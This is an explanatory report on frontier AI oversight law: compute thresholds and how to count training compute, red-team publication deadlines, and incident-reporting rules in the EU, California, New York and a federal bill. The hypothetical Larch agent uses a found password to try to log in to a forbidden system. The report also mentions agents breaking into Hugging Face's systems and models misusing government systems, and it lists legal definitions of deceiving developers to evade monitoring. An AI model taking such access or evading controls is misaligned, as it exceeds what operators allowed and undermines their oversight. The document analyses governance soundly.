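# Compute disclosure, red-team publication deadlines and incident reporting lines for frontier AI

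## What outsiders cannot see, and the three tools meant to show it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments and the public get most of what they know about a frontier model from its developer, which largely decides what to tell them. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed three tools to change this. Developers can disclose how much computing went into a model once the amount passes a set threshold. They can publish outside testers' findings within a fixed time. Developers, their staff and the public can report AI incidents to a body outside the company through a permanent reporting line.

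### What the developer knows at each stage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model on that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and yields a "base model" with a broad stock of information. In post-training they refine the base model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, alternating this with tests until the model does what they want. They connect the model to other software, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful requests, and deploy it inside the company, to customers, or both. After release they monitor how it performs and keep changing it.

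Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, one of the thresholds at which legal duties begin. Fifty thousand such chips, running at 40 percent of full speed, would need about two months. The developer knows the exact figure for its own model, but outsiders often have to guess. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of models, *Data on AI Models*, and marks its least certain compute figures as "speculative" because they may rest on partial information about hardware, on test scores or on leaks. Some developers give figures too vague to narrow the estimate much, such as "months" of training.

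*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that training data and training compute were among the topics on which they disclosed least. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year before, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition rewrote many of the indicators and added companies. Still, some firms clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but withheld it in 2025.

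Before a model goes on sale, and sometimes instead of selling it, the developer's own staff use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Many people outside the industry do not know about this internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders can learn about a public product regardless of what its maker discloses, because users complain, researchers probe it and rivals compare it with their own. Internal use produces almost none of this information. The internal version may also carry more risk. Staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may give them access to the company's code or let them launch training runs.

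*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that only the developer has: how long its models typically run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool the systems that monitor it. The paper counts a model as internally deployed even if customers can also buy it, so long as the developer uses it for this kind of privileged work. Kwon and Casper count only models that stay inside the company. The wider definition seems more useful, because outsiders can buy a model and still know very little about what its developer does with it.

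Outsiders may come to see less of what AI companies build. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some interviewees thought outsiders would still learn a good deal through commercial pressure, leaks and boasting.

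Developers test their models throughout. One method is red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for dangerous abilities or ways around safeguards. When people outside the company do this, it is called external red-teaming. A red team can follow up on whatever looks promising, unlike an exam with fixed questions. It can also miss problems, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a clean result does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the testers had little time or access. Companies publish many other kinds of test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often say too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen.

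After release, the developer also holds the records of what people do with the model and what goes wrong. An incident usually means an event in which an AI system causes harm. This definition is too narrow for systems that act on their own, which might hurt nobody and still cause a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant steps that nobody asked for and breaks through limits that its operator set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, often by luck. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a rise in documented AI incidents, though these include only the cases that outsiders heard about.

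### Why developers may stay silent

The case for compulsory disclosure starts from a company's incentive to stay silent. A company that announces a dangerous flaw in its own model may lose customers and face lawsuits, while much of the risk from saying nothing falls on people who never bought the product. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure, in which a producer doesn't bear all the harm it causes to society. They add that a developer that delays a release for more testing can fall behind a less careful one.

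Companies that disclose incidents voluntarily put themselves at a disadvantage. After OpenAI chose to describe how its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Arnold and Llerena (2026) worried in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that firms which volunteer information will face more scrutiny than firms which do not. A disclosure duty on all firms removes much of that disadvantage, because competitors can no longer safely stay silent.

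*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how tobacco and oil companies withheld what they knew. Tobacco manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming fairly accurately, but the company kept calling such forecasts speculative. Those companies hid things they had established, whereas AI developers are often unsure themselves what a new model can do. Bommasani and colleagues accept this, which is why they want outside evaluation as well as disclosure. Making a company hand over its test results achieves little if it ran poor tests. It could even do harm, since a developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for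 the tests as well.

Companies sometimes have a reason to be open. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 index, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. But the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues, who did the scoring, suspect that these firms want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

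Opponents of compulsory disclosure say that it gives away trade secrets, helps attackers, slows innovation and, in the United States, may amount to compelled speech. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the industry is so closed that companies could reveal much more before any of these problems became serious. Much of the information already exists in internal documents, and competitors know some of it. This argument is persuasive for general descriptions of risks and safeguards but weaker for details of compute. Even Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, concede that a competitor could learn of a new training run from such details well before the model's release.

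Even if the information is disclosed, someone has to be able to judge it, and there have to be consequences when it is bad or false. Arnold and Llerena object that reports may end up in a state agency with little authority, in which case society bears the burden of reporting for little benefit. Officials also need to know what they are looking for. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It also concedes that benchmarks often fail to capture the abilities that matter. An official with a full set of test results might therefore still not recognise a dangerous model.

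### One model, followed through a year

Larch is an invented model. Its developer begins training it in January and uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP in all. In April the company's engineers start using Larch for their own research, with most of its safeguards off. In May an engineer asks an agent running on Larch to repair a failing program. The agent finds a password in a shared folder and tries to log in to a system that is off limits to it. The login fails because the password has expired, and the engineer spots the attempt in the logs the next day. In June outside testers get two weeks with a nearly finished version. Larch goes on sale in July. In September a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's records.

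If the developer had to disclose its compute at the start of training, officials would know in January that it was building a very large model. They could not learn this from red-team results or incident reports, because there would be no model to test yet and nothing would have gone wrong. They would still not know what Larch could do, because compute is at best a rough guide to ability. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which training compute does not capture. A smaller model with better post-training might also be just as dangerous without reaching the threshold.

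The testers' findings would come out around the July release, or some weeks later if the deadline runs from the release. Readers might learn that the testers talked Larch into giving help it should refuse. They would learn about the version the engineers had been running since April with its safeguards off only if the developer had let the testers try that one too. Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

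When people speak of incident reporting, they usually mean events like the September break-in. A good report on it would show what a real attacker did with the model and which safeguard failed, which no test in June could show, but it would arrive after the hospital had lost its records. The attempted login in May is the more useful warning, but it would reach an outside body only if the reporting line accepted near misses and the engineer or the company thought it worth reporting. If the engineer had never read the logs, there would be no report. From April to July, the incident line is the only one of the three tools that could give outsiders new information about how Larch behaves.

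### From a reporting club to "trust but verify"

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) was an early and fairly complete proposal for getting this kind of information out of companies. The public AI Incident Database already held more than 2,000 reports, but they concerned tangible harms from systems in use and left out near misses and dangers that developers foresaw. An executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain.

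The proposal sorts information by who should receive it. Information about how a developer builds a model, including its compute, data and upcoming training runs, goes only to government. Test results, incidents, near misses and safety measures go to government, other developers and independent experts. A developer receives this second kind of information only if it contributes its own. Kolt and colleagues thought companies could run the scheme voluntarily, with reports that hide the developer's name from competitors and deposits that members get back as long as they take part in good faith. Alternatively, governments could require it and combine penalties for false reports with a safe harbour, a legal promise that a company will not be punished for what it reports in good faith. The membership rules give a company a reason to join but much less reason to report anything embarrassing once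 it has joined, and Kolt and colleagues list incomplete and inaccurate reports among the main dangers to their plan.

They also say governments would need the security to protect sensitive reports, the technical skill to understand them, the legal power to respond and enough independence to do so impartially. They think governments would have to build up much of this, which would take time.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a prominent AI safety bill in September 2024, arguing, as CalMatters reported, that it would curtail innovation, and asked a group of academics what to do instead. Their final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared in June 2025 and called its approach "trust but verify". The report accepts that developers understand their own technology best and should describe its risks. It recommends verifying what they say through independent testers with legal protection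 for their work, employees who can raise the alarm without losing their jobs, and a system for reporting harmful events. Kolt and colleagues had limited the reports to governments, companies and chosen experts, but Bommasani and colleagues wanted much more of the information made public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm.

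California turned much of this into law in September 2025 with SB 53, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put such laws into practice, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies have the power to check. Kwon and Casper reviewed the California and New York laws and found no independent means of verification in either. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that officials hear enough about serious incidents, which suggests that much of the verification is not yet in place.

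## What current laws and bills require

As of December 2026, frontier developers work under two sets of rules, one in the European Union and one in California. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. At the federal level, the United States has only a bill, the FRONTIER Act, and two White House measures. The first is an accord that six companies signed voluntarily in September 2026. The second is an October statement in which the White House told all AI companies to report incidents immediately.

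| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal FRONTIER Act | White House Accord and October statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | Frontier developers, with more duties in two tiers of revenue and spending | Accord: six signatories. Statement: all AI companies |
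| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | None |
| Must developers disclose the compute figure? | Yes, to the Commission, not to the public | No | No | No | No |
| What they must publish, and when | Summaries of safety documents where needed, with no fixed date | Safety framework; transparency report by a model's release | As in California | As in California, plus redacted audit reports within 30 days of receipt | A roadmap for safety controls by 31 December 2026 |
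| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | "Immediately" |
| Recipient | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority for the 24-hour notice | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another authority for the 24-hour notice | Commerce Department; police for the 24-hour notice | Federal officials |
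| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | None stated |
| Status | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Accord voluntary; statement cites no statute |

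Most of these laws and bills use compute only to decide who is covered. The California and New York laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but neither requires them to report the actual amount to anyone. The federal bill wouldn't require this either. It would make larger developers register with the Commerce Department every year, but the registration covers only names, addresses, owners and contact people. Only the EU requires developers to give officials the compute figure itself.

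Deadlines for publishing outside evaluators' findings are even rarer. California and New York require developers to publish a transparency report no later than a model's release. The report must cover the developer's risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part in them, but the developer writes it and doesn't have to publish the evaluators' own reports. The FRONTIER Act sets a fixed 30-day deadline for audits, but not for red-teaming.

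### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy, along with a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Developers of models above these thresholds had to report to the government, but not to the public, on the training, the protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the results of red-team tests.

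The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. Congress had passed no law of its own, so President Trump could end the scheme by revoking the order, which he did in January 2025. California and New York both still use the order's number.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. Larch used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times that threshold. If its developer meant to sell it in Europe, the notice would be due around the start of training. The developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than one would expect from the compute used. It must also keep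 technical documentation that includes the amount of compute and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

A Code of Practice spells out how companies can meet the Act's broad duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still binds it, and it has to show the Commission by other means that it complies.

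The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the kind of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyse the root cause and describe what the company did about it. California and New York only allow a developer to amend its first report. The European follow-up requirement seems better, since a company will often not know the cause of an incident within a few days.

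Kodama and Chen explain that under the Code, a signatory should also engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or safer, and give them adequate access. This access can include model versions with minimal safeguards, and the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release. Larch's testers had ten business days in June. The Code sets no deadline for publishing the evaluators' findings. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

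The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

### California

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. It adds duties for "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and protects its model weights. It must then follow that framework, and Kodama and Chen note that each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because they are more likely to be fined for breaking a commitment than for making a modest one.

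Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Larch's developer would have had to send one while its engineers were running the model without most safeguards, but the public would not have seen it.

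The law's incident section, reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

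These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated incident information. There are so few frontier developers that this report may have to be vague to conceal which company had an incident.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote mentions only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up could train a model above the compute threshold long before it earned that much. It would have to report incidents, but SB 53 would set no fine if it failed to.

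### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of California's SB 53, including its compute and revenue thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the faster incident deadline as one of the main differences from California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.

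When a reporting deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and a company could argue that it had not discovered the incident until it finished investigating. That argument is harder to make in New York, where the deadline can start from a reasonable belief, which a company can have well before it is sure.

Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, large developers also send it quarterly summaries of their assessments of internal use. They must file a separate statement of who owns them or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the more serious kind, which includes failing to report an incident, and up to $3 million after that. The office will issue its own anonymised report on incidents from January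 2028.

New York can also write rules that add "reporting or publication requirements", so it might be able to set a deadline for publishing outside testers' findings without passing another law. Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour incident deadline and also starts in January 2027.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A fast deadline does little if hardly anything has to be reported. The California and New York laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

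- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

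"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

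Neither of the two events in Larch's year would clearly qualify under either law, so a developer could read both laws carefully and report nothing. Nobody was hurt when the agent tried to log in to a forbidden system in May. Using a password it had found might count as deception, but the company could easily argue that one failed login did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hospital break-in in September did harm, though probably not to 50 people or at a cost of $1 billion, and a criminal was directing the model. The European Code would probably cover the break-in, as a serious cybersecurity breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure, but not the failed login.

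The FRONTIER Act would widen the American definition of an incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would both count, even if nobody were injured. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so Larch's developer could still argue about whether the login qualifies.

### The FRONTIER Act

No American federal law deals specifically with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, September 2026), but some general laws apply to some AI incidents. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on notifying people whose personal data leaks. These laws protect investors and the owners of data, so a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked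 and nobody lost money.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the bipartisan bill was drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) starts with the familiar threshold of 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it.

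All frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. A "large" developer, one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

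The spending test improves on California's rule because it covers companies that spend heavily before they earn much. It would still miss a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue, because a company has to meet both tests. Unlike California, the bill would fine any frontier developer that failed to report an incident.

The auditor would check each year whether a company had followed its own framework. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's safety practices were good enough, including for internal use, and would report at least every six months. Under the bill, protection is good enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It is hard to see how a verifier would measure either the benefits or the risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

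Some of the details are well thought out. The developer could not make the verifier's fee depend on the result. The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a gentler version first. The verifier would also have to describe any material limits on what it was allowed to see.

The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit or verifier's report within 30 days of receiving it. It could redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details, its methods of preventing risk, and anything that might endanger public safety or national security, but it would have to describe and justify what it removed. The Commerce Department could see the full text. If a redaction in a verifier's report seemed too broad, officials could ask the department to review it.

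This is a real publication deadline, but it does not cover red teams hired before a release, whose findings would reach the public only in the developer's own transparency report. It also does not cover the verifier's urgent reports. If a verifier decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the developer and the Commerce Department, but the bill does not require anyone to publish that warning.

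Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continued. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Defying such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. This would probably displace much of the California and New York laws, although lawyers could argue over the word "new". In return, supporters of those laws would get a wider definition of an incident and stronger outside checks, but the yearly audits would begin no sooner than a year after the bill became law. Verifiers might start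 later still, because the Commerce Department would first have to write rules and license them.

### The White House Accord and the October demand

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

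The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, and a public roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. All five commitments are voluntary. They set no deadline for finishing the audits, and none covers publishing the auditors' findings.

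The October demand was worded much more firmly. Anthropic had told the government that its models had misused government and other systems, and the administration's AI task force responded with a statement to the whole industry. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed it in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Under the statement, companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and the process "is not optional". The task force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers and to a national security obligation, but cited no statute. Curi and colleagues point out that it also did not say what would happen to a company that stayed silent. The demand may be enough to frighten a company that wants good relations with Washington, but it is much weaker than a law that a court can enforce.

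The statement also never defined an incident, so a company trying to obey it in good faith would have to guess what counts. Read literally, it would cover Larch's failed login and many other trivial errors, whereas the state laws would probably cover neither of the serious events in Larch's year.

The task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. In November the task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). This is close to the safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024, but for now it is only a recommendation.

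State law could make the federal process enforceable for some developers. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal standard violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. New York has a similar provision. If Michael's process is strict enough and California designates it, a company that opts in and then fails to report could face a state fine for not following federal guidance.

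## Training compute as a threshold and as a disclosed fact

A developer has to count its training compute to know whether a law with a compute threshold covers it. The total depends on how the developer counts and which parts of the development process it includes.

### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the training text reaches it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the chips run a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They then run a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Adding these together gives a simple formula:

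training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the developer trains the model on the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice.

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, the formula should use the number of active parameters. Suppose the model above had 2 × 10^12 parameters in total, of which 4 × 10^11 were active for each token. Using the total would give 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the correct figure.

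The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is below 100 percent because chips spend some of the time waiting for data or for each other. A training run on 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) takes about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

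These two estimates could easily describe the same training run. They differ by about a tenth, and a utilisation of 44 percent would close the gap. The overlap helps an inspector because a developer that understated its token count would also have to explain what its chips were doing for the rest of the time.

A small difference can still matter near a threshold. Suppose the developer follows pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, and this takes another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The first estimate rises to 1.01 × 10^26, just above the American threshold of 10^26, while the second rises to 9.1 × 10^25, which is below it. The developer could then choose the method that suits it. The choice makes no difference under the EU's threshold of 10^25, because both estimates are about nine or ten times that amount.

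The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 percent of the figure it reports. For an estimate of 1.01 × 10^26, the true value could be from 7.1 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. The developer must also write down its assumptions. The 30 percent margin seems reasonable for a model far above the threshold, but a model close to it needs a firmer rule about which estimate counts.

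### What belongs in the count

IBM told Wan and colleagues that it spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, including only $2 million on the final pre-training run. Processing the data took $4 million, searching for good training settings $2 million, and post-training and its experiments another $2 million. These figures measure money, not operations, but they suggest how much a compute count could miss if it covered only the final run. Writer, the other company that disclosed its costs, spent about four-fifths of its total on the final run.

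The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. All operations count equally, so speeding up training with less precise arithmetic does not reduce the count. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission will follow the guidelines when it enforces the Act.

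Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, offer seven principles that are not tied to any one law. The first is to count everything technical that a developer spends on a model, including versions it later discarded. Otherwise, they argue, developers will move work into activities the rules leave out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out discarded branches of development, which Casper and colleagues call a loophole.

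The next two principles are exemptions. A developer need not count the compute others used to make open models and datasets that it got for free, partly because it often cannot find out how much they used. It also need not count work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data. Without this exemption, such work could bring a company under a law. The remaining principles allow reasonable estimates, require an itemised report that an auditor can check, set separate triggers for cost and compute, and call for regular updates, perhaps every three or six months.

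| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and most fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Count | Count |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | May leave out | Count |
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | May leave out if only the staff learned from them | Count |
| Safety testing | May leave out | May leave out if it does not also improve capability |
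| Someone else's free open model, used as a starting point | Count | May leave out |

The largest disagreement is over distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, uses 10^24 FLOP to generate private training material with it and another 6 × 10^24 to train a student called Twig. Under the Commission's rules, Twig's total is 7 × 10^24, below the European threshold. Casper and colleagues would also count Larch's own training, for a total of about 3.1 × 10^26, above every threshold now in use.

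The developer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but this figure left out the training of its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. R1 was itself a further-trained version of V3, so simply adding the two models' totals would count the same pre-training run twice.

The two approaches reverse their positions on open models. If a company builds on weights that someone else released, the Commission adds the compute used to train them to the new model's total. Casper and colleagues would leave that compute out because anyone can already download the weights. They would make an exception for a developer that released the weights itself within, say, the previous six months, because it could otherwise publish a half-finished model and restart the count at zero.

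Europe is more lenient with companies that modify another developer's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Larch, a third is 10^26 FLOP. Another company could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Larch, nine times the threshold for a new model, without taking on those duties. The rule protects the many businesses that make small adjustments, but because the limit is a fixed share, it allows larger modifications as the original models grow.

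### Why lawmakers chose compute

In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the standard defence of compute thresholds. They argued that compute is quantifiable and rises with capability and risk, and that developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Casper and colleagues still base their case on these points.

Timing is probably the best argument for using training compute as a threshold. A company has to reserve chips months ahead, so it knows roughly how much compute a model will take before there is any model to test. Officials can therefore get earlier warning than a test of the model's capabilities could give them. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, their notice must give it to two significant figures and explain the method. If it is below, they must keep tracking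 the total during training.

A large training run is also hard to hide. The example above uses 25,000 chips for 100 days, or 60 million chip-hours, which would cost $120 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The run also leaves a record in contracts with chip makers, data centres and power companies. An inspector could compare the invoices with the training logs without seeing the model's weights.

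Officials have no routine way to verify the training compute that developers report, although compute is easier to check than most facts about an AI model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the European, American and British approaches and finds that all of them rely on developers' reports. None has an independent technical method for confirming the reported figure or finding a training run that the developer never mentioned.

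The last advantage of a high threshold is that it exempts small firms. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's comments suggest that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A university laboratory won't pass even the European threshold by accident, and it can check whether a model is below the threshold with one multiplication.

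### How well compute predicts what a model can do

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so a law based on compute would miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones.

Some later evidence is more favorable to compute as a measure than Hooker's assessment was. Where a developer reveals too little for either formula, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. When it tested the method on known models left out of the fit, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25. The estimates could not be this close unless test scores depended substantially on compute.

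But this result depends on the choice of models. Epoch fitted the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it did not apply the method to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its predictions were also far off for some models, such as DeepSeek-V2, which was trained with 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. Compute predicts test scores fairly well among models of a similar age and type but much less well across different ones, and a legal threshold has to work for all models over many years.

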